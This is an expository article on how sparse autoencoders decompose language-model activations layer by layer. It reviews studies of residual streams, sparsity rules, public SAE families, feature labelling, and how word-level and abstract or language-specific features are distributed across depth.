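# What sparse autoencoders show about the layers of a neural network

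## How a sparse autoencoder reads one layer of a transformer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each vector of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned dictionary. Researchers call these entries features, and many features respond to something a person can name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes one feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another that responds to discussions of neuroscience.

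A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and an ordinary SAE covers the activity at only one of them. Training one SAE per layer and comparing the dictionaries gives only indirect evidence of what each layer represents and whether layers specialise. All the layers add to one shared vector, so a feature found at one layer may come from another. Separately trained SAEs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

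### Layers and the residual stream

Most of the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test subject, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward part) then processes each token position separately. Researchers number the layers from 0, starting at the input. To compare models of different sizes, they also give a layer's depth, which is its position as a fraction of the total.

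Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running vector at the token's position, the residual stream. The stream is therefore a sum:

stream after layer L = starting vector + outputs of layer 0 + outputs of layer 1 + … + outputs of layer L

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream because it holds "the total sum of previous output". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) points out that a single attention or MLP output is typically only a small fraction of the stream it is added to. Much of what is in the stream after layer 20 was therefore already there after layer 19.

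Researchers attach SAEs at three main places in a layer. A residual-stream SAE reads the running sum, normally after the MLP has added its output. An attention-output SAE reads only what the attention part produces, and an MLP-output SAE reads only what the MLP produces. An MLP-output SAE at layer 20 therefore shows work done in that layer, while a residual-stream SAE there reads everything accumulated so far and may find a feature that layer 4 computed. Some releases also include transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input.

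### Superposition and the dictionary

Interpreting each of a token's 768 numbers separately mostly fails, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) builds on the hypothesis that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The network can do this by giving each feature a direction that is nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the others. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are almost perpendicular. The features then interfere with each other, but the interference stays tolerable as long as few of them are active at once.

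If that picture is right, the job is to find a set of directions such that a few of them add up to any given activation. An SAE does this in two steps. For an activation vector x,

f = σ(Ex + c) (encoder)

x̂ = Df + d (decoder)

The autoencoder multiplies x, the layer's activation vector for a token, by the matrix E, which has one row per feature, and adds a list of offsets c. The function σ then sets most entries to zero, which gives f, the list of each feature's activation strength on this token. The matrix D has one column per feature, called the feature's decoder direction. To compute the reconstruction x̂, the autoencoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to a constant vector d. Bloom's dictionaries have 24,576 features for 768 dimensions, 32 times as many. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while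 keeping f sparse.

### Three ways to enforce sparsity

The early method uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and adds a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, the L1 penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

A larger λ gives fewer active features. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every active feature. Suppose a feature has a decoder direction of length 1 and a true strength of 5. If f is the SAE's estimate of that strength, training minimises (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 4.5. Halving all the strengths and doubling the lengths of the decoder directions would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the directions at length 1 or, like Templeton and colleagues, multiply each strength by its direction's length inside the penalty.

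*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the sparsity penalty, so the loss is only the reconstruction error. Its TopK rule instead keeps the k largest entries of the encoder's output and sets the rest to zero. The average number of active features per token, which researchers call L0, is then k. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, regardless of how much there is to represent.

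JumpReLU lets the number vary. Each feature has its own learned threshold θ, and

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

with a penalty of λ times the number of active features. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain the advantage with a feature whose encoder output is high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. Say the values are 5 and 1. Plain ReLU lets the false 1 through. Lowering the offset by 1 removes it but turns the true 5 into 4. A threshold of 2 removes the 1 and leaves the 5 alone. The difficulty is in training, because a small change in the threshold usually changes nothing and so gives no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient of the average loss instead, from the activations that happen to fall close to the threshold.

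In tests on layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK at the same L0. Human raters found the features from both about equally interpretable. Both rules remain in use. For example, *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses TopK to avoid the shrinkage that L1 causes.

The sparsity rule affects comparisons between layers because vectors in the residual stream tend to grow longer with depth. If they double in length, the squared error grows fourfold but the L1 penalty only doubles, so the same λ gives the penalty half as much weight relative to the error. Bloom used one λ for all 12 SAEs and reported this problem after a reader, Georg Lang, pointed it out. The average number of active features in those SAEs rises from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, and at least part of that rise may come from the penalty's lower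 relative weight.

In the same table, explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures, falls from 99% to 92% between those layers. More active features should have improved the reconstruction, so the fall suggests that the later activations are harder to break into a fixed number of parts. Gao and colleagues also found that error rose through the layers of GPT-2 small, except at the last two, where it dropped. They used TopK SAEs and scaled the inputs to equal length.

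Dictionaries of the same nominal size can also differ in how many of their entries are in use. Some entries, called dead features, almost never activate. In Bloom's set, about 80% of the entries were alive at layer 0, and all of them were alive from layer 6 onwards.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model has a residual stream of only two numbers and uses two directions, both of length 1. The direction a = (1, 0) means "this token is a verb", and b = (0.6, 0.8) means "this text is French". After layer 6, the stream at some token is (3, 4). That equals 5b, so the French feature has strength 5 and the verb feature is absent.

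Layer 7 then adds 2a, and the stream becomes (5, 4), which equals 5b + 2a. A residual-stream SAE at layer 7 with these two directions in its dictionary gives French a strength of 5 and verb a strength of 2, even though layer 7 added only the verb part. An SAE on the layer's own output would receive only (2, 0), so only its verb feature would activate.

Because a and b are not perpendicular, measuring how far (3, 4) extends along a gives 3, although no verb is present. An encoder row of (1, −0.75) for a corrects for this overlap, giving 3 − 3 = 0 after layer 6 and 5 − 3 = 2 after layer 7. The row (0, 1.25) for b gives 5 after both layers. The direction used to detect a feature can therefore differ from the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction.

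Adding a third direction, c = (0, 1), gives the dictionary more features than dimensions. The vector (3, 4) can now be written as either 5b or 3a + 4c. The sparser choice is 5b, which has one active feature instead of two. The vector (5, 4) equals both 5b + 2a and 5a + 4c, which each have two active features. An L1 penalty is lower for 5b + 2a, whose strengths sum to 7 rather than 9, but a penalty that only counts active features is the same for both. Other vectors in the training data would normally determine which one the SAE uses. If it used 5a + 4c, the SAE at layer 7 would show French disappearing and a new feature c appearing, when the model had only added 2a.

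Features often carry over between layers in real models, as b does here. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) tried to build a multi-layer dictionary by joining features from single-layer SAEs. They kept picking features at different layers that stood for more or less the same concept, and had to devise a way to screen them out. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* instead trains one SAE on all the layers.

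### Four meanings of "specialises"

The claim "layer 20 specialises in French" can mean that French can be read at layer 20, that it is most common there, that the model first computes it there, or that the model uses it from there. Evidence for one of these meanings often doesn't support the others.

Readability is the weakest claim. Showing that French is readable at layer 20 requires a feature there that fires on French and not on other text, tested on passages that were not used to choose it. Templeton and colleagues showed that strong activations of their example features occurred on the right topic, but they had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires when its topic comes up. Even a perfect result would not single out one layer. In the toy model, for example, French is as readable after layer 7 as after layer 6.

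Showing that French is most common at layer 20 requires the same count at every layer, using SAEs of similar width and L0 trained on similar text. It also requires choosing whether to count the French features in each dictionary or the tokens on which they fire. These two counts can diverge because a wide SAE often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones.

To show that layer 20 is the first to compute a feature for French, researchers need to observe that the feature is absent from the residual stream before layer 20, present afterwards, and present in the output of that layer's attention or MLP part. The absence is the least certain of these, since an SAE can lack an entry for something the model does represent, and wider SAEs regularly contain features that narrower ones lack. It helps to trace a feature's causes back through earlier layers. Cunningham and colleagues did this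 with a layer 5 feature that fires inside parentheses and predicts the closing one, looking for the earlier features that make it activate. Some features may not be computed in any single layer because several layers each contribute a part, which Anthropic's researchers call cross-layer superposition.

Only an intervention can show that the model uses a feature. Researchers usually use ablation, which removes the feature's contribution during a forward pass (one run of the model on a text). When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fires on apostrophes, the main effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token, which is expected if the model relies on the feature to finish words like "let's". To tie the use to a particular layer, a researcher has to ablate at more than one point. Removing a French feature from the residual stream just before layer 20 withholds it from layer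 20 and all later layers, while removing it just after layer 20 withholds it only from the later layers. The difference between the two effects is roughly what layer 20 itself does with the feature.

Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Say It!* that a feature that is easy to interpret may still have little influence on the output. They had the model Gemma 3 4B play the word game Taboo in Italian, describing a target word without using certain forbidden words. For each forbidden word, they found the feature that fired most strongly at layer 29, then pushed the residual stream away from those features' directions. The features had some influence, since the share of descriptions that obeyed the rules rose from 34.0% to 55.7%, but listing the forbidden words in the prompt raised it to 91.2%.

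### Public sets of SAEs

Some of the best-known early SAEs can't be used to compare layers, because each study covered only one. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected abstract features, and Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Covering every layer takes far more computing power and storage. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes). Most researchers therefore rely on a few public families of SAEs, each trained with one recipe.

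The main SAE families for GPT-2 small are Bloom's and the one that Gao and colleagues released. OpenAI's code for the second family lists five sites per layer. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Google DeepMind's Gemma models have two SAE families.

| Family | Model and layers | Sites | Features per SAE | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | GPT-2 small, all 12 | Residual stream before each layer | 24,576 | L1 |
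| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, all 12 | Residual stream after attention and after MLP; attention output; MLP output; MLP neurons | About 32,000 or 131,000 | TopK |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42 layers), all; 27B, three layers | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | About 16,000 and 65,000 (2B) or 16,000 and 131,000 (9B) at every layer; up to 1 million at a few | JumpReLU |
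| *Llama Scope* | Llama-3.1-8B, all 32 | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoder | About 32,000 and 128,000 | TopK |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, all | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoder | About 16,000 and 256,000 at every layer; up to 1 million at four | JumpReLU |

Bloom's and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 are numbered differently. The configuration on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, shows that each of Bloom's SAEs reads the residual stream before the layer whose number it carries. Bloom's "layer 0" SAE reads the stream before any layer has changed it, whereas the OpenAI residual-stream SAE that Neuronpedia lists under the same number reads it after layer 0. A feature at "layer 6" in Bloom's set should therefore be compared with one at "layer 5" in OpenAI's.

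The Gemma families remove some of the problems in Bloom's set. Lieberum and colleagues scale activations to a common average size before training, so that the same penalty has roughly the same effect at every layer. McDougall and colleagues also train each SAE towards a target L0, which is 10 or 100 for the SAEs that cover every layer. They trained the wider SAEs on four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, which makes small and large models easier to compare. They also repeated some training runs with different random seeds, so researchers can check how much two SAEs trained on the same layer differ. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team writes that it has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, but it continues to release them as tools.

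### How features get their labels

A dictionary with 100,000 entries is too long for people to read, so language models write most of the labels. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. A language model reads passages on which a feature fires and describes what they share. It then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will fire on each token of new passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Among the first five features in one layer 1 dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means the predicted strengths tended to be lower where the actual strengths were higher.

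McDougall and colleagues use a simpler test, in which the language model receives a feature's description and a shuffled list of passages, and picks out the passages on which the feature fires. *Llama Scope*, whose labels come from GPT-4o, counts about 10% of its features as uninterpretable.

A label can score well and still be imprecise. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well because it covers every case where the feature fires, and the score gives little weight to the many other uses of "stop" where the feature doesn't fire. They expect this problem to grow as dictionaries get larger and features get narrower. A survey that sorts features by label would list this one under "stop", even though the feature depends on a phrase.

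Labels may also be less reliable in some layers than in others. Cunningham and colleagues found that their features scored much higher for interpretability than those from older methods in early layers, but that this advantage shrank with depth and almost vanished in the final layer. One explanation is that SAEs work less well in late layers. Another is that late features are often best described by their effect on the next token, while the labelling procedure uses only the text on which a feature fires. In either case, a drop in interpretable features in late layers is weak evidence that the model's representations have become less orderly.

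## Surveys of the features found at each depth

Surveys of whole models give stronger evidence that early layers hold features for words than that later layers hold features for abstract patterns, although both claims are part of the most widely repeated finding about depth. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, many features in the first layers correspond to particular tokens, but so do many in the last layers. The features in between are hard to classify, and how abstract they look depends heavily on how researchers label and count them.

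### From word senses to long-range patterns

Among studies that use sparse dictionaries, the claim goes back to Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021). In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, they studied BERT, a 12-layer Google model that reads a whole sentence at once rather than from left to right. They used sparse coding, which has the same kind of dictionary as an SAE but replaces the encoder with an optimisation procedure that searches for the few entries that best rebuild each activation vector.

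Yun and colleagues trained a single dictionary on the outputs of all the layers, so they could follow one feature through the whole model. For each feature and layer, they averaged the 1,000 highest activation strengths. For some features, this average peaked in an early layer and then fell slowly, while for others it rose gradually and peaked in the second half of the model.

The early-peaking features usually stood for one sense of one word. At layer 0, for example, one feature fired most strongly on "left" in any sense. By layer 4, its strongest activations were all on "left" as a verb meaning "departed". To check this beyond the top examples, the team used the Brown corpus, where every word is labeled with its part of speech. A classifier given only this feature's strength at layer 4 separated the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 96.5%,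 compared with 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech.

Most features that peaked after layer 6 responded to patterns across a phrase or sentence. For ten of these, Yun and colleagues took the 200 strongest activations at each of four layers and counted how many fitted the pattern. Five of the ten show how much they varied:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
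| Measurement with a converted unit in brackets | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| List of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two patterns emerge late, as the claim predicts. But three of the ten were above 90% at layer 4, and eight had passed that level by layer 6, halfway through the model. The best examples of later abstraction are a feature that fires on any repeated text, whatever the words, and another that fires on the opening of a biography. Their curves looked like those of the sentence-level features, so the team had to read examples to tell the two kinds apart. The evidence that features keep getting more abstract in the upper layers therefore consists of selected examples rather than a count of each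 kind at each layer.

Later SAE studies report similar findings for the early layers. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) notes that many early features in Gemma 2 2B correspond to a single token. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that 45.7% of layer 0 features in a model of patient records fire on only one type of token.

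### How many features are active at once

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) measured how many features each layer needs to represent a token. They ran four small BERT models (Tiny, Mini, Small and Medium) on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and applied sparse coding to each layer separately, with dictionaries 16 times as wide as the activation vectors.

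Simply counting the active features gave too high a number on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They therefore used a measure that gives weak features less weight:

normalised loss = (‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)) / (λ × largest strength)

The numerator is the usual training loss, averaged over tokens, and the denominator is the largest strength, also an average. If the reconstruction is perfect, the measure equals the sum of the strengths divided by the largest one, so strengths of 4, 4 and 2 would count as 2.5 features. On the artificial data, the measure stayed close to the true number of features up to about 20.

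In the BERT models, the measure was generally lowest for the starting vectors, rose with depth and fell in the last layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model detects more and more features and then keeps only those it needs for its prediction.

The evidence for this rise and fall is thin, because BERT Tiny has only two layers and even BERT Medium has only eight. The team also used one λ for all the layers of a model, as Bloom did for GPT-2 small. Dividing by the largest strength removes differences of scale from the final score, but not from the penalty's effect on which features become active. The team limited this problem by choosing values of λ that kept explained variance above 98% at every layer. Even a reliable count would show only that the middle layers have more features, not whether the extra features are more abstract.

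### Features tied to tokens at both ends

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) surveyed every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B using only the weights of the models and their SAEs. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, with 16,384 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B and 32,768 for Llama.

A language model's embedding matrix turns each input token into a starting vector, and its output matrix turns the final vector into scores for the next token. Liu and Deng used these matrices to test each feature in two ways. In the input test, they compared the feature's encoder row with every token's embedding to find the tokens most likely to activate it. In the output test, they used the logit lens, applying the output matrix to the feature's decoder direction to find the tokens that the feature makes more likely.

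Liu and Deng count a feature as "semantic" if it meets three conditions. Its ten highest-scoring tokens must be similar in spelling, their embeddings must point in similar directions, and the scores must be concentrated on a few tokens. They set each cutoff at the median for one reference layer, then used the same cutoffs at every layer.

"Semantic" here means tied to a coherent group of tokens, which is close to what Yun and colleagues would call word-level. One feature that counts as semantic, at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". Another promotes "Ex", "ex" and "EX", which are related more by spelling than by meaning.

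On average, 24% of features in one Gemma model and 26% in the other passed the output test. The share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end. The input test gave a similar pattern, which is unsurprising because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output.

Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices for input and output, and there the two tests pick out different groups of features. Many features in the first layers passed the input test, but almost none did after the first third of the model. The pass rate for the output test started near zero and climbed to more than 50% at the final layer. The two rates cross at layer 11, where both are below 1%, and Liu and Deng treat this layer as the boundary between the groups.

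Llama's two groups suggest that the U-shape in Gemma arises because early features recognise the current token and late features predict the next one. If so, many features in the last layers concern particular words, as in the first layers, so the last layers are not simply the most abstract.

The size of the semantic group depends on the cutoffs. When Liu and Deng raised them from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the average pass rate on the output test in the Gemma models fell from about 50% to 10%. The cutoffs had much less effect on the shape of the curve. The ranking of layers always had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original ranking on the output test, though the correlation was as low as 0.72 on the input test in Gemma 2 2B.

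Another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, also classified each feature by whether its top five tokens had one coherent meaning. Its answers matched the test closely, with an average kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). However, this check left out borderline cases, because it used only features that met all three conditions or none.

Ablation gave more direct support. Liu and Deng removed up to 100 semantic features, one at a time, at eight layers each of Gemma 2 9B and Llama, using text where the features fired strongly. The typical change in the score of the feature's top token ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a non-semantic feature with a decoder direction of similar length at the same position changed that score by at most 0.13. In Gemma 2 9B, the effect was smallest at layer 20 and largest at layer 40, which fits the idea that late features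 act directly on the output.

Features that fail both tests may still have a meaning. A feature for "this text is French" might make thousands of words slightly more likely without favouring any small group. Features can also influence attention. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, and takes information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. Liu and Deng calculated how each feature's decoder direction would affect the queries and keys in the next layer. The effects were largest in the middle layers of all three models, where the fewest features are tied to tokens.

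In both Gemma models, the number of features with a specialised role in attention also rises and falls every two layers. This matches the design of Gemma 2, which alternates between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text. Llama's layers don't alternate this way, and Llama doesn't show the pattern. The method for training the SAEs doesn't alternate either, so the pattern almost certainly comes from the model. However, it may not come from the features, because the calculation multiplies them by the next layer's attention weights, which could produce the pattern on their own.

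### Which depths are easiest to describe

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, approached depth through the quality of feature labels. They trained a language model to read a feature's decoder direction and write a description of it. During training, they favoured descriptions from which another model could write text that activated the feature. They then scored the descriptions on 300 new features per layer, using three measures:

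- **Generative accuracy:** a language model writes ten sentences from the description. The score is the share of sentences that activate the feature to at least half its known maximum.
- **Input score:** a language model writes five passages that should activate the feature and five that should not. The score is the share of features that fire more strongly, on average, on the first five.
- **Output score:** the researchers amplify the feature while the model writes, and do the same with two random features. The score is how often a language model can use the description to pick out the right set of texts, so guessing would give 33%.

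The survey of Gemma 2 9B covered layers 4, 12, 20, 29 and 37, which lie at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the model's depth. All three scores peaked at 30% depth and dipped at 50%. At 70 and 90% depth, the input score recovered to above 80%, but the output score kept falling to its lowest value at 90% depth.

The main results, which cover two layers in each of three models, help to show how general the dip is:

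| Model and layer | Approximate depth | Generative accuracy, He and colleagues | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia's default labels | Input score, He and colleagues | Output score, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 50% | 46% | 21% | 77% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 75% | 55% | 28% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 20% | 54% | 38% | 83% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 50% | 27% | 16% | 51% | 38% |
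| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 50% | 58% | 34% | 68% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 80% | 52% | 28% | 78% | 77% |

In Gemma 2 27B, feature labels have much lower generative accuracy at layer 22, in the middle of the network, than at layer 10. Part of the gap could come from training, because He and colleagues trained their labelling method on 40,000 existing labels at layer 10 and only 20,000 at layer 22. But generative accuracy also fell sharply for the four other methods they tested, including Neuronpedia's default labels, so the training set can't be the whole reason.

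In Llama, generative accuracy was higher at the middle layer than at the later one for all five methods, while the input score was lower. A dip at half depth therefore tells us more about Gemma 2 than about transformers in general. With 300 features, sampling error also gives a score of 80% a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

A dip in scores at the middle layers would make sense if features there are the least tied to particular words, as Liu and Deng's results suggest, because a short description would then be less likely to produce the right text. But the scores also depend on how well the SAE works at that layer and how well the labelling model has learned to interpret its features.

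The low output score at 90% depth is more surprising, because Liu and Deng found that late features have the clearest effects on output tokens. The labels may be the cause, since He et al. first trained their model on Neuronpedia's descriptions, which cover what activates a feature but not which output tokens it promotes.

### The shape of the dictionary

Li and colleagues compared layers without using labels. They treated the decoder directions in each of Gemma 2 2B's residual-stream SAEs as a cloud of points and measured how evenly the cloud spreads. The eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix give the spread along each of its main axes. They would be about equal in an evenly spread cloud, but here they fell roughly as a power law, with the k-th largest proportional to k raised to a negative power.

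That power was −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. At layer 12, the spread along the 100th axis would be about 11% of the spread along the first, compared with 33% at layer 0, so the middle-layer features are more concentrated in a few shared directions. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may act as a bottleneck that compresses information into abstract concepts, but they describe this only as a hint.

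They also found that features with similar directions tend to fire in the same passages, more so at layer 12 than at layer 0. At layer 12, features for code and mathematics form a recognisable cluster. Both results are consistent with a shift from separate features for tokens at layer 0 to groups of features for topics at layer 12.

But the SAE may account for some of the pattern, because the eigenvalues of the raw activations fell much more slowly than those of the features. The power also varies between sets of SAEs. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports powers from −0.54 to −0.72 for other SAEs, all steeper than the one at layer 12 here.

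A second measure of clustering is harder to use because the study's account of it is inconsistent. According to the text, features are most strongly clustered in the middle layers, but according to the chart's caption, those layers have the lowest "clustering entropy". The study defines low values as weak clustering.

### Where surveys draw the line between words and concepts

A survey needs a rule for what counts as abstract before it can report that abstraction rises with depth, and surveys use different rules. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses one of the more explicit rules. A language model reads ten strong activations of a feature and looks for what they share. The feature counts as a concept if one idea best explains at least six of them and no surface rule is enough by itself. Surface rules include exact tokens, fixed phrases, named entities, punctuation and local syntax.

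By that standard, Yun and colleagues' feature for African names would be a surface pattern, and their feature for lists of nouns probably would be too, although they placed both at the middle level. Liu and Deng's "Ex, ex, EX" feature would also be a surface pattern, although it counts as semantic under their test. The same features could therefore appear to become more abstract with depth under one scheme but not another.

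Even within one scheme, the categories overlap. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), GPT-4 had to assign each feature to one of five categories: semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction or other. Two graduate students who separately sorted 500 features disagreed on 14%, most often over whether a feature was semantic or about prediction. Features in the prediction category track the model's uncertainty about the next token, but a feature that does this can also respond to a topic. If late layers have more of these mixed features, as Liu and Deng's results make likely, the labels will be least reliable in the layers where the claim about abstraction depends on them most.

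Strong activations can also suggest the wrong label. Yun and colleagues described one feature, based on the examples that activated it most, as a detector of several adjectives in a row. They then edited its strongest example, a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". The feature's strength was 9.5 on the original text. Swapping the first four adjectives for neutral ones, such as "natural" and "smooth", lowered it to 6.2, while deleting three of the four lowered it only to 7.8. If the feature only detected runs of adjectives, the deletion should have lowered its strength more than the swap did, so it probably responds partly to the expression of an opinion.

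### Dictionary width and circular counts

The number of features a survey finds also depends on the width of the SAE's dictionary, which is the number of features it can hold. Liu and Deng found that 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B's SAEs concentrate attention on a few targets, compared with 10% in Llama's. They suggest that width is one reason for the difference, since the Llama dictionaries are twice as wide. When a wider SAE splits a feature, each part can be too weak to meet a fixed cutoff. Comparisons between layers of the same model avoid this problem if every layer's dictionary has the same width.

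Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, instead used wider dictionaries for deeper layers because they expected those layers to contain more features, and more abstract ones. They trained an eight-layer model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot, to see how it represented themes such as gender, marriage and class. Their SAEs had 2,688 features in the first two layers, 3,584 in the next three and 4,480 in the last three.

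Mahran and Simbeck then ran 665 short prompts through the model, each labelled with one or more of 11 concepts. They counted a feature as selective if it reached a strength above 5.0 and fired on between 5 and 150 prompts. The number of selective features rose from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh, with 142 in the eighth. They attribute this to the "greater density of features encoded in later layers". They had already assumed this when setting the widths, so the count isn't independent evidence for it.

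Dictionary width explains only a small part of the increase. The deepest dictionaries are 1.7 times as wide as the first, while the number of selective features grew 37-fold. Selective features rose from 0.15% to 3.3% of the dictionary.

The fixed cutoff of 5.0 may matter more. Between the first and last layers, the squared reconstruction error grew 13-fold, even though the reconstructions matched the direction of the original vectors more closely (cosine similarity rose from 0.71 to 0.83). This suggests that the activation vectors became much longer. Reconstructing longer vectors generally takes stronger feature activations, so more features would pass 5.0 in deep layers even if the number responding to each theme stayed the same.

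The deeper features were no better at detecting their concepts either. Average precision, which measures how well a feature ranks prompts containing its concept above the others, stayed between 0.22 and 0.27 at every layer. To find out whether deeper layers have more features for these themes, Mahran and Simbeck would need SAEs of equal width, a similar share of dead features at each layer, and a cutoff that scales with each layer's typical activation strength.

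## Tests with chosen inputs: languages, scripts and grammar

Researchers can decide in advance which property to look for, instead of labelling every feature. They choose texts that differ in that property, such as the same sentences in French and in German. Then they find the features that respond more to one set than the other and plot them by layer. These tests suggest that language models share many features between languages in their middle layers and have more language-specific features near the output. The evidence on the first layers looks contradictory, mainly because researchers have counted different kinds of features there.

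However, texts rarely differ in only one property. English and French sentences also use different words, so a feature that fires on the token "the" separates the two languages well, even if the model has no general representation of English at that layer. Spelling and word frequency cause similar problems. The tokenizer often splits a rare word into several tokens but keeps a common one whole, and a feature may respond to the fragments. The strongest designs keep the token the same and change only its context. Others compare translations of one text, or change the text in one way, such as shuffling its words, and check whether the same features still respond.

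### Features that fire in one language

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted a score that other researchers had used for single neurons. They named their version SAE-LAPE, where LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. They ran text in 15 languages through Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model from Meta, and recorded the features of TopK SAEs trained on each layer's MLP output. The method treats each feature as follows:

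1. For each language, find the share of tokens on which the feature fires at all.
2. Divide these shares by their sum, which gives numbers q₁, q₂, … that add up to 1.
3. Calculate the entropy, −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …). It is 0 if the feature fires in only one language and highest if it fires equally often in all of them.
4. Keep the feature only if there is a language in which it fires on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the example texts.
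5. Assign the feature to every language whose share in step 1 is at least half of the largest share. If that is only one language, the feature is language-specific.

Take three invented features and three languages, and suppose that A and B fire in nearly every French text:

| Feature | French tokens | Spanish tokens | German tokens | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 0.60 | French-specific |
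| B | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0.97 | Shared by French and Spanish |
| C | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0 | Dropped as too rare |

For feature A, the shares add up to 50%, so step 2 gives 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, with an entropy of 0.60. The maximum for three languages is ln 3, or about 1.10. The threshold of half the largest share is 20% for A, and neither Spanish nor German reaches it. Spanish does reach the threshold for feature B. Feature C is the most specific of the three, but it fires too rarely to count. A feature for the French word "chien" (dog) would behave like C.

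Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages were distributed similarly across the layers, while those shared by nine to 15 were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Language-specific features also appeared mostly in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

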